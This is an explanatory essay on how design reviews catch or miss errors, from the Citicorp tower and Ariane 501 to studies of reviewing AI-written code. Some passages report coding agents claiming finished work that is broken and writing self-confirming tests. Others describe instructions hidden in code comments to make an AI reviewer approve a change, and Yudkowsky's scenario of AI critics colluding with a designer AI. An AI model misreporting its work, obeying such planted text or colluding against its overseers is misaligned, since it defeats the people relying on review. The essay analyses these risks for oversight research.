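William LeMessurier was the structural engineer of the Citicorp tower in New York, a 59-storey building that stands on columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. The tower opened in 1977. The next year, after a student asked about the columns, he rechecked its resistance to wind. The public first heard the story in 1995, when Joe Morgenstern told it in *The New Yorker*.

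The building code required engineers to consider wind blowing straight at each face, and the tower met that requirement. LeMessurier now calculated that diagonal wind increased the force in some of the diagonal braces by 40%. He also knew by then that the builders had joined the braces with bolts instead of the stronger welds in his original design. The force at the joints increased by 160%.

The 40% increase becomes a 160% increase because the building's weight, which presses each joint together, offsets part of the wind's pull. Suppose the weight presses with 75 units and the wind pulls with 100, leaving a net pull of 25. If the wind's pull rises by 40% to 140, the net pull becomes 65, or 160% more. When two numbers are similar in size, a modest error in one can cause a large error in the difference between them.

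LeMessurier told the owners, and welders strengthened the joints at night over the following months. Engineers at NIST later calculated that diagonal winds may have been no more dangerous to this tower than winds blowing straight at its faces, so he may have overestimated the danger. Even so, his check raised a question that nobody had asked before the design was released. He was checking his own work, which shows that designers can find their own errors when something prompts them to re-examine an assumption. The repair was possible because welders could reach the faulty joints and no storm strong enough to test them had come.

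### Why structures often survive what checkers miss

Errors in calculations are common, but few buildings fall down, largely because of protections that work even if nobody finds the error.

**Margins.** Under the US rules for highway bridges, engineers design for 1.25 times the weight of the structure and count on only 0.90 of the calculated strength. A part that just meets both rules can carry about 1.39 times (1.25 ÷ 0.90) the load expected from that weight, so it should still hold if the designer underestimates the load by about a quarter. FIGG estimated only about half the true load and also overestimated the strength, so the errors used up the margin.

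A beam that safely carries ten tonnes will carry five, so one load test with a heavy load gives engineers evidence about every lighter load of the same kind. Aircraft makers, for example, bend a wing until it bears one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. Test results for programs don't generalize in this way. The clinic's box for extra retention years worked with 1, 2 and 5, but nobody could infer from those results what it would do with −7.

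**Gradual loading and warning.** A structure takes on its load in stages, beginning with its own weight, and the worst storm may be decades away. Steel stretches and concrete cracks before giving way, so people have time to get out or add supports. The Florida bridge cracked about three weeks before it collapsed. Someone still has to recognise a warning and act on it, and the engineer whose calculation is in doubt should not make that decision.

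In many structures, neighbouring parts can carry the load when one part fails. The Florida bridge had a single line of members, so no other part could carry the load when the joint broke.

These protections also hide errors. If a margin absorbs a miscalculation, nobody learns of it, so the fact that a firm's buildings are all standing is weak evidence of how well its checkers work. Josephson and Larsson found signs that errors also stay hidden during construction. In *The Role of Early Detection of Human Errors in Building Projects* (2001), they describe how several errors and defects accumulate before anyone detects one, and argue for planned inspections at earlier stages.

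Software usually lacks these protections. One wrong character can change a program's behaviour completely, whereas a beam 1% too thin is about 1% weaker. A second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the first, which is why both guidance computers failed on the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A program can go from its first run to its full workload in a minute, on every computer that has it, and a wrong result often looks just like a right one.

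The clinic can build some of these protections around its deletion program. It can move expired records to a locked store for 90 days before erasing them, which gives staff time to notice that a current patient's file is missing. It can also cap nightly deletions. If about 20 records normally expire each night, the program can stop and alert someone when it finds more than 50. The version that counts from a patient's first visit would probably hit that limit on its first night, because it would try to delete every long-standing patient's records. The cap would not stop a program that copied records to an outside address, or one that deleted a single wrong file each night.

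## Reviewing software written by AI systems

The clinic's cap on nightly deletions works the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the program, but a review may not. Nearly all the detection rates measured for human reviewers come from code and designs that other people made. When the author is a model, reviewers lose several useful clues and have far more to read. At one company that pushed its developers to use AI, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers can read everything, but in a test on 90 changes they accepted at least 45% of the faulty ones.

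### What is different about a model's code

Many AI-written changes come from *coding agents*, AI models that edit files, run commands and submit changes for review. Suppose the clinic gives an agent its retention rule and the agent counts seven years from the first visit instead of the last, the same mistake the hurried programmer made. The programmer's version might have had an unfinished function or a confusing name, which would have led a reviewer to look harder. The agent's version is tidy, with sensible names and a comment that describes it as deleting records after the retention period. A model can write wrong code as neatly as right code, so a reviewer can infer very little about correctness from neatness.

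The agent will probably write the tests too. Its test creates a patient who first came eight years ago, runs the program and confirms that the record is gone. The test passes because it is based on the same misunderstanding as the code. Some of the reviewers that Gonçalves and colleagues watched took passing tests as a sign that a change was sound, which would be a mistake here. To guard against this, the clinic can have someone who knows the rule write down a dozen imaginary patients, including one with two visits eight years apart, and what should happen to each record, before anybody sees the program.

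Reviewers of agent-written code also have no author to question. The person who gave the agent the task can say what they asked for, but may not know why the code works as it does. That person is often the only reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in public software projects on GitHub, the developer who launched the agent was the only person who examined the code for 40.1% of agent-written changes. The corresponding share for human-written changes was 21.5%. The developer who launched the agent is badly placed to notice that it misunderstood the request, because they already know what they meant by it.

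Models also seem to make a different mix of mistakes than people do. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared people's code with code from three models and found that the models' code was simpler and more repetitive, but had more unused pieces, leftover debugging code and high-risk vulnerabilities. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran automatic checkers over code from similar models and found badly structured classes and reused names that human programmers rarely produce. Newer models may behave differently, and much of what such checkers count is untidiness that does not affect what the program does. Still, a review checklist based on the past mistakes of a team's own programmers may direct reviewers to the wrong places.

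### More code than people can read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company whose management had ordered developers to double their output. As AI came to write about 90% of code changes, their number rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

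Before the order, 11% of changes went in without human review. Afterwards there were 3.1 times as many changes, and about 32% went in without human review. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled. Approving a two-line change without comment may be reasonable, but it leaves no evidence that anyone read the code.

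People who did engage with AI-written changes worked harder on them. The study compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. Developers did not undo a larger share of their work, as reverts, which take a merged change back out, rose by a factor of 1.4 per developer while changes rose by a factor of 1.8. This is mildly reassuring, but somebody has to notice a defect before reverting it, and humans read a smaller share of the changes.

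The translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a more extreme case. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), Bun's creator describes using AI agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner discloses that he works at Anthropic, the AI company that made the model the agents used, and that he used a version of the model before its release. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he had an interest in the project's success.

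According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and each piece had two AI reviews before it went in. Nothing compiled at first, and the agents spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes Sumner saying he spent most of 11 days monitoring the agents, reading their output for problems and having the process adjusted. The final change added more than a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,500 hours to read it once, which is more than a year of full-time work.

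Sumner's confidence came instead mainly from a test suite with a million checks, along with the AI reviews and the match between the new code and the old. These are good reasons to trust a translation. The tests could check a program written in any language, so the agents did not have to invent a standard for their own work, and the old program served as a reference. The clinic's new deletion program has no predecessor and no tests except those somebody writes for it, so Bun's example gives the clinic little reason to skip reading the code.

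The surge in new code may also subside in some projects. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted one coding agent. The projects added 281% more lines in the first month, but the increase faded after two months.

### Whether people are reviewing less

The trend in public projects looks quite different from the one at that company. Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025 more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

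Part of the disagreement comes from how reviewers are classified. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who launched the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both choices defensible and conclude that such data can't settle the matter.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted contributors equally instead of changes. A few very active contributors whose changes got little review could produce that pattern. Contributors the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once, had the lowest review rate, which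 fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Comments per thousand lines dropped for every kind of change, including those with no trace of AI, though developers may have used AI for some of these too.

An organisation that wants to know how many of its AI-written changes are reviewed should define "reviewed" before it counts them. The safest definition treats a change as reviewed only if someone other than the person who launched the agent read it.

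The amount of review also varies between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared five commercial agents on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. Changes by GitHub Copilot received an average of 3.6 human reviews each, while those by Devin and OpenAI Codex typically received one or two quick reviews. Changes by Claude Code waited longest for a first review, a median of 12.6 hours, probably because they were several times larger than the others. The review records covered 51% of Copilot's changes and only 5% of Codex's, so the averages may mostly describe changes that had already attracted attention.

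Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers found more problems, or that they had more trouble understanding the code or getting the agent to fix it.

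### What gets through

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, collected 675 security-related changes that AI agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects up to mid-2025. Reviewers ought to be especially alert when checking changes of this kind. The researchers ran an automatic scanner on the code before and after each change to see which warnings were new.

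| What the project did with the change | Changes | Changes with a new security warning |
|---|---|---|
| Merged it | 354 | 51 (14%) |
| Rejected it | 219 | 29 (13%) |
| Had not decided | 102 | 24 (24%) |

The merged changes were about as likely to have a warning as the rejected ones. If warnings are a fair sign of flaws, the reviewers' decisions did almost nothing to filter out flawed code. At least 57 of the 87 warnings about *path traversal*, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, were in code that projects merged. Reviewers often rejected changes for other reasons, such as missing tests or inactive discussions.

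The scanner's warnings indicate only possible flaws, and reviewers may have correctly judged some of them harmless. They may also have had agents remove other flaws before the final version. But a scanner takes minutes to run, and reviewers who had run one would at least have known about the warnings before deciding.

Kraishan followed merged changes for 90 days to see how often developers took them back out:

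| Author of the change | Typical size (lines) | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed detectably from people, in opposite directions. Tasks were not randomly assigned to the agents, so Codex may have received easier ones. Kraishan also identified reverts from the wording of later changes to the same file, which can miss rewrites that aren't described as reverts and may count reversals of other changes.

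Kraishan found that 2.9% of the agents' changes contained a pattern associated with vulnerabilities, compared with 4.6% of people's changes. This seems to contradict Cotroneo and colleagues, who found more high-risk vulnerabilities in AI-written code. The difference may arise because Kraishan's agents worked in popular projects, where people had chosen the tasks and could correct the results. There is no good general figure for how often AI-written code is defective, so a review leader should take the prior in the formula for clean reviews from the organisation's own records for the agent that wrote the code.

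### What developers say about it

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Asked what made reviewing this code difficult, 55% named large changes or changes to many files, and 51% named spotting problems in code that looks plausible. Only 2% said that it was generally not difficult. Developers also reported that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken (41%) and often produced output that was plausible but wrong (39%).

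All of these findings are self-reported. People know what they find difficult, but they can't report defects they never noticed, so these percentages aren't detection rates and can't be converted into them. The researchers recruited volunteers mostly through social media and a paid survey site, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing hurried, duplicate and suspicious ones.

The answers show that many developers who review an agent's code carefully do not check its actions as closely. An agent can delete data or read stored passwords while it works without leaving any sign in the finished code, so agents often ask permission first. About half of the respondents said that they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, but 61% of this group often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 67% among the other respondents, and the difference could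 easily be due to chance. Careless approval was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), even after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much each person used agents.

Even a careful review of the code doesn't show what the agent did to the computer it worked on. The clinic should give the agent a copy of the software with invented patients and no access to real records. The clinic then won't depend on a tired person checking a long series of permission requests.

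### The missing detection rate

None of these studies shows what share of defects human reviewers find in AI-written code. That would take an experiment in which reviewers examine code with known defects, some of it written by models and some by people, without knowing which is which. A brief search turned up no such experiment from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist.

In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained a model to write critiques of code and compared it with hired human reviewers. ChatGPT wrote the code, and contractors deliberately inserted some of the bugs. The model caught more bugs than the people did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer that did not exist. Both the code and the critiques came from models that are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

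An organisation can run a small version of the missing experiment by giving its reviewers AI-written changes whose defects were found later. Real model mistakes are better test material than planted ones because the AI reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* missed more of them, and people may too. Until it has its own figure, an organisation should treat 60% as an optimistic estimate of the share of defects a person catches by carefully reading AI-written code.

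### What AI reviewers catch

Since people can't read everything, many teams have a second model review each change. Shen and colleagues tested three Anthropic models as reviewers on 90 changes that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard, mostly because they failed stronger tests. The reviewers could read and run the whole program, but could not see the stronger tests or use the internet. Each model reviewed every change at three *effort* settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

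| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | Correct changes rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 (67%) | 26 (47%) | 25 (45%) | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 (65%) | 33 (60%) | 27 (49%) | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 (78%) | 35 (64%) | 28 (51%) | 4 |

Reviews by Opus at high effort cost about 12 cents per change and typically took less than a minute. If one incoming change in six is wrong, roughly the proportion Shen and colleagues calculated for Django changes that had passed the original tests, about 9% of the changes Opus accepts at high effort are still wrong, compared with 17% before review. That reduction is worth 12 cents per change, but Opus's acceptance alone is not enough to justify releasing a change.

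At low effort, Opus gave a verdict without first recording any reasoning in 18 of its 90 reviews. It accepted the change in all 18, including six changes that were wrong. A manager can look for such reviews in the logs, just as they would look for a colleague's twelve-minute approval of 1,800 lines.

The real error rates may be lower than the table suggests. The stronger tests came from the official fix for each problem, and for 32 of the 55 wrong changes they may have required something the original request did not include. Without those 32, Opus at high effort accepted 8 of 23 wrong changes, or 35%. Its detection rate would then be 65%, close to the 60% typical of human inspections. But 23 changes is a small sample, and a single AI model decided which 32 to question. Shen and colleagues also corrected 11 labels after the reviews were in, although they followed written rules and the corrections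 went in both directions. Two of the three researchers work for a company that uses AI reviewers in its product, so they had no obvious reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

In many of the failed reviews, the model had described the problem. The three models produced 495 reviews of wrong changes across the three effort settings. In 257 of these, about half, the model named the defect that made the change wrong, but in 111 of those 257 it accepted the change anyway. It may have thought the problem lay outside the request, which could sometimes be right. AI models classified all these reviews, and no person checked the classification.

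A team should therefore have someone read the reviewers' comments on important changes, even when those changes were approved. Shen and colleagues did not count the concerns that reviewers raised while accepting correct changes, so it is unclear how much time this would waste.

### How a small test can mislead

Vendors and researchers often test AI reviewers by running them several times on a few planted defects. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026) shows how easily such a test can produce a false success. Kwon ran each version of the reviewer three times on each of 8 cases, for 24 attempts per version. A version that looked at the code twice found the planted defect in 22 attempts, and one that looked once found it in 14.

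The 24 results come from 8 tests, each run three times, and a model that finds a defect once usually finds it again. In 21 of the 32 combinations of case and reviewer, all three attempts succeeded or all three failed. The results are therefore weaker evidence than 24 separate tests would be. With separate tests, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1.7% of the time, and most researchers would call it significant.

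Counting by case, the version that looked twice did better on five cases, did worse on none and tied on three. If the two versions were equally good, the chance that all five differences would point the same way is:

2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16 = 6.25%

That is above the usual 5% limit. The same correction raised the figure for a second comparison, between one of Kwon's versions and an outside tool, from 1.9% to 10.9%. Looking twice may still help, since 8 cases are enough to detect only a very large effect. Kwon estimates that a proper test would need 12 to 25 cases.

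If an AI reviewer caught a planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, a buyer should ask how many different defects were planted before paying for it. With a budget for 24 runs, it is better to plant 24 different defects and test each once.

### Whether writer and reviewer miss the same things

A second model helps most if it notices what the first one overlooked, but in practice the same model often writes and reviews the code. Among the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, 928 began with an agent reviewing agent-written code, and in 94% of these the agent was reviewing its own work.

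The Django experiment suggests that related models tend to miss the same errors. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong changes and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. Between them they rejected 34, compared with about 42 if they had missed changes independently. The outcome depended far more on the change under review than on which model reviewed it or how much effort it used. Some of the shared misses may be changes that were acceptable after all, which two sensible reviewers would both pass.

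Running the same model again seems to help even less. Opus reviewed 20 of the changes a second time at high effort and gave the same verdict on every one. Kwon saw more variation. One first pass found 15 of 24 defects, and another with identical instructions found 20.

There are reasons to expect a model to be worse at finding mistakes in its own code than in another model's, although these results don't show this directly because they compare reviewers with each other. A model that misreads the clinic's rule while writing the program may well misread it the same way while reviewing. Shared training can also make reviews less reliable. Given only the description of a problem, Opus could reproduce about two thirds of the new lines in the official Django fixes, which it had presumably seen in training. It accepted wrong changes more often on the problems whose fixes it remembered completely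 (57% against 31% at high effort). It may have compared the change with the fix it remembered instead of with the request, but those problems may also have been harder to review.

Choosing a reviewer from a different developer is an easy precaution, but two models given the same few lines will still miss problems that those lines don't show. For the clinic, the dozen imaginary patients would probably help more than a third model, because the person who wrote them had information that none of the models had.

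### The case for ending human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that coding agents have made routine human review redundant. He calls the common practice of requiring a person to approve code written by an agent a dead end for two reasons. First, people are poorly suited to finding subtle mistakes in hundreds of plausible lines, so they approve code because it looks right and passes the tests. Second, the time people have for review doesn't grow as agents write more code, so the queue gets longer and the reviews get worse. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their hours reviewing. He proposes that independent agents review most changes and that people review high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable.

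*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In online discussions of such practices, some developers criticised the quality of the resulting public code. Others insisted that people remain responsible for the code they merge, or wanted human review for selected concerns.

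Monperrus offers no new data, but the figures from the company with the doubling order support his description of human review under pressure. Reviewers there coped by approving changes without comment. Requiring a human signature on every change would have produced more of these approvals and perhaps a false sense of safety.

Monperrus is much less convincing when he says that AI reviewers can already supply the missing assurance. His main evidence is that agents now resolve more than 80% of the problems on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests for judging the solutions. Shen and colleagues drew their Django changes from a version of that collection. By their count, stronger tests reject 18.6% of the solutions that the version's own tests accept, and their AI reviewers accepted about half of the wrong changes they saw. Monperrus also describes agent reviews as deterministic,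 meaning that the same input always gives the same result, which doesn't fit Kwon's two first passes. And he argues that people rarely find deep bugs by relying on the Microsoft research from 2015, which gives no detection rate.

Monperrus acknowledges that an AI reviewer may silently approve a change it doesn't understand, so he proposes running several different agents and requiring them to agree. The overlap between Opus and Haiku suggests that this helps only modestly, at least with related models. He also accepts that a model that writes a certain kind of vulnerability may fail to notice it, and recommends specialised models for security.

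He also warns that an attacker can hide instructions in a comment or a name in the code, telling the AI reviewer to approve the change. Human reviewers don't face this problem, and nobody has fully solved it. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which an AI reviewer judged security changes designed to deceive it with an average accuracy of only 55.4%, so an AI reviewer is a weak defence against an author who is hiding something.

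Evidence from daily use is mixed too. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions AI agents made in reviews, compared with 56.5% of those from human reviewers. Developers may have ignored some good AI suggestions, but the ones they adopted increased the code's size and complexity more than human suggestions did. The developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* said that AI review helped with speed and quality, yet those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up.

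Agarwal and colleagues based their account of the dispute on 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, sorted with the help of an AI model. They conclude that whether software gets better or worse depends on the team's expertise and how it organises review, not on AI. Their sources are opinions, often from enthusiasts and vendors, so the theory still needs testing. But it fits the data better than a rule that people must approve everything or a rule that they must read nothing.

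A team with 20 hours a week for review can read about 8,000 lines a week at 400 lines an hour. If its agents write 80,000 lines in that time, people can read only a tenth of them, so the team has to choose which tenth. Picking whichever files the agents finish when reviewers are free is a poor way to choose. At the clinic, people should read the few dozen lines that decide which records to delete, and an AI reviewer and a scanner can check the rest.

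## Deciding what a passed review says about later effects

Suppose people at the clinic have read the few dozen lines that matter most, an AI reviewer and a scanner have gone through the rest, and nobody objects. The manager now has to decide whether to run the program. People often take a passed review as support for three claims at once:

- The program meets its specification.
- The specification is right.
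- Using the program will have limited effects.

A reviewer can check whether the program meets its specification using only the program and the written rule, though even a careful review probably misses about 40% of the defects. Judging whether the rule is right also takes facts that neither document contains, such as what the law requires and whether the records system stores the date of a phone consultation. Whether the effects will be limited depends on all of this and on which other clinics will copy the program, who will modify it, and how long a record can be missing before anyone notices.

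Doubt about each claim lowers the chance that all of them hold. If the manager is 90% sure that the program meets the rule, 90% sure that the rule is right if the program meets it, and 80% sure that nothing will go wrong in later use if both are true, the chance that all three claims hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%.

Even a program that fails its specification can do little harm if it has little power. The cap on nightly deletions limits the damage from mistakes that reviewers missed. The best evidence that a program's effects will be limited therefore usually comes from the setting in which it runs, and the review record contains little information about that setting.

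### Ariane 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, according to the European Space Agency press release *Ariane 501* (1996). The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traces the loss to software that had worked on an earlier rocket, Ariane 4.

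Two identical units measured the rocket's movements, one active and one on standby. They ran the same software, which engineers had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The failure went through these steps:

1. One part of the software aligned the unit before lift-off. Its results had no use in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart quickly after a late hold in the countdown, which they had done once, in 1989.
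2. One value in this calculation depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, which built up five times faster on Ariane 5 than on Ariane 4.
3. The software converted the value into a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold numbers above 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion failed.
4. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. Its writers had random hardware faults in mind, where a healthy backup can take over. But the backup had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason.
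5. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, and the main computer used it as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles hard over, and the force of the air tore the rocket apart.

The supplier had followed the specification, so a reviewer who checked the unit's response against it would have passed the unit. But the specification was wrong for Ariane 5. The project partners had agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of it, and nobody had worked out that an error in a function with no use in flight could destroy the rocket.

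Engineers had considered this type of error. They found seven variables that could cause it and protected four, leaving three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%. They reasoned that physical limits or large safety margins would keep those three within range, which was true on Ariane 4. The source code did not include this reasoning, and the Board concluded that the large amount of documentation had in effect, though unintentionally, hidden the decision from outside reviewers.

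Tests could have exposed the mistake. The supplier could have fed a unit simulated signals for the new trajectory, but nobody required this because the trajectory was not in the specification. Engineers had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The Board accepted their technical reasons, but pointed out that a system test is supposed to check whether the parts work together. After the accident, simulations with the real trajectory reproduced the failure.

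The Board called reviews the overriding means of preventing failures and wrote that they deal with thousands of problems in a programme of this size. It also praised the engineering and documentation. But the reviewers had not fully analysed the limits of the alignment software or realised that the tests could not reveal them, and the Board concluded that "the review process was a contributory factor in the failure".

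The Board's recommendations apply well beyond rockets. It wanted reviews to include outsiders and to "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". It also recommended that reviewers list every implicit assumption about the values that equipment supplies, give the documents that justify a decision as much attention as the code, and receive an explicit list of restrictions on use. The Board preferred to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct, whereas the programme had treated it as correct until somebody showed a fault.

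Ariane 4 flew with the same type of software without this failure because its trajectory kept the value within range. An approval therefore covers a design in a particular setting. If the second clinic's records system leaves the last visit blank for patients who only phone, and the program reads a blank as a very old date, it will delete those patients' records even though the first clinic's review was sound. Similarly, officials assessed an early, milder version of the 737 MAX's flight software that differed from the version later used.

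### Can people check the work of a better designer?

The reviewers of Ariane 5 examined work by engineers about as capable as themselves. People who think about advanced AI disagree about whether review can work when the designer is much more capable than the reviewers.

Drexler thinks people can review the later effects of plans that superintelligent systems propose, and uses medical research as an example. Other writers had worried that such a system, told to cure cancer, might steal resources or kidnap test subjects. Drexler replies that nobody would sensibly give one system the whole job. Many systems would each do part of it, and people would oversee the steps where law and ethics already require oversight, such as experiments on living subjects. AI tools would describe each proposal's likely consequences for people, and models that predict human concerns would direct the reviewers'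 limited attention. Other AI systems would act as critics and examine each plan's scope and effects. Drexler claims that this arrangement "scales to superintelligent proposers and critics". He still worries about people who use AI services to do harm, and about services that interact in ways that produce risky behaviour nobody intended.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues the opposite in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities like a person's, and he is concerned with systems well beyond that level. His argument runs roughly as follows:

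1. Such a system searches through options that people never consider, so they can't mentally check all the possibilities.
2. Its output takes effect through the real world, which nobody fully understands, so people can't tell whether the consequences will be good by inspecting the output.
3. The output that matters most is a plan for a *pivotal act*, something big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. People can't do this today, so the plan must rely on facts they don't know.
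4. They therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan would do. If they could, the AI would be weaker than people in that field.

He compares the situation to showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century. Even with a correct drawing, they would not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physics they don't know.

Yudkowsky also rejects AI critics as a solution, because AIs that are capable enough could cooperate against the people who set them up as rivals. The AI that wrote a design could promise the AI checking it a share of the gains, or hide in the design the code for a new AI that would divide the gains between them. He thinks people won't solve these problems in time and on the first attempt that counts, though he doesn't claim they are impossible to solve in principle.

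Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied within days in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but considers the claim about checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In research and development, he writes, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He says that he states most of his disagreements without argument, and that this one is not part of his central hopes for making AI safe.

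In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. He adds that a team needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether the site works. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike concedes that people miss many bugs when they read code, but argues that it is much easier to judge whether a bug is real once a second AI model has pointed it out.

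John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, disputes the general rule in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He thinks the intuition comes from a class of mathematical problems called NP, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. He writes that we can conclude from them only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". His counterexample is programs that *halt*, or eventually stop. Anyone can write one, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

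In the discussion under the post, a commenter on Christiano's side replied that a customer can reject unclear work, for example by asking for a clearer program when they can't tell whether the one they got halts. Wentworth answered that this works badly against an adversary, who will look for a program that seems clear to the customer but isn't. He added that whoever checks a program has to consider every possible input. The commenter granted that an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to watch everywhere, but said that AI delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a bad product. Another participant objected that a person can confirm each flaw an AI points out and still have no reason to believe it when it reports that none remain.

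In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth restates his view, arguing that most things in his house are bad in ways he didn't notice when he bought them, such as a desk and screen that make his neck sore hours later. Buyers don't know what to pay attention to, so makers have no reason to fix these problems. He adds that with AI, a single property is enough to cause trouble if people need it to survive and can't easily check it. Commenters objected that Wentworth was denying that checking is *easy*, when Christiano had claimed only that it is *easier* than producing.

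This objection is correct, and it explains much of the dispute. Suppose a program takes 100 hours to write and 30 hours to check thoroughly. Checking is much easier than writing, as Christiano says. But if the clinic can spare only three hours, the check will miss a lot, as Wentworth fears. To decide on a release, the manager needs to know what a three-hour check catches, not how the effort of checking compares with the effort of writing.

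### What the measurements support

The studies of human and AI reviewers support different parts of each argument. Reviewers did well when they had a trusted reference, such as a chip's layout, and badly when they had to think of something themselves. Most of the people who had missed the unchecked quantity missed it again after being warned that the code contained a vulnerability. They had plenty of time and very little code, so the general rule that checking is easier than producing was little help to them. But once they saw the answer, they mostly blamed inattention or a focus on other things, which supports Leike's argument because people seem able to recognise flaws they can't find.

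The AI critics that Drexler and Leike have in mind could therefore help, provided that they find the flaws and someone acts on their findings. In the Django experiment, AI reviewers often named the fatal defect and approved the change anyway, and people already knew about the cracks in the Florida bridge when it fell. The critics also have to differ from each other. Two related models missed many of the same Django errors, so a group of AI critics can fail even without the kind of collusion that Yudkowsky describes.

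No experiment tests Yudkowsky's argument directly, because nobody has reviewed a plan from a system as capable as the ones he means. The Ariane 5 failure lends some support to his point about the real world, because the reviewers did not foresee it even though the designers were ordinary people and the mechanism was simple arithmetic. But his argument is narrower than it may seem, since it concerns people predicting *all* the effects of a plan. People regularly check sudoku solutions and mathematical proofs they could not have found themselves, because the property they check is narrow and exactly stated.

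A reviewer can often make the property narrower by asking for more than the artifact. For example, you can make a number that is the product of exactly two primes by multiplying two primes, such as 101 × 103 = 10,403. To check 10,403 without knowing its factors, you can divide it by one prime after another, but for a number with many hundreds of digits, no known method for ordinary computers would finish in a reasonable time. If the maker also supplies the two factors, the check takes one multiplication and two tests of whether a number is prime, which computers can do quickly even for very large numbers. Similarly, the clinic can require its AI service to deliver the program with an argument for its correctness that a reviewer can follow, and can send back any program that lacks one.

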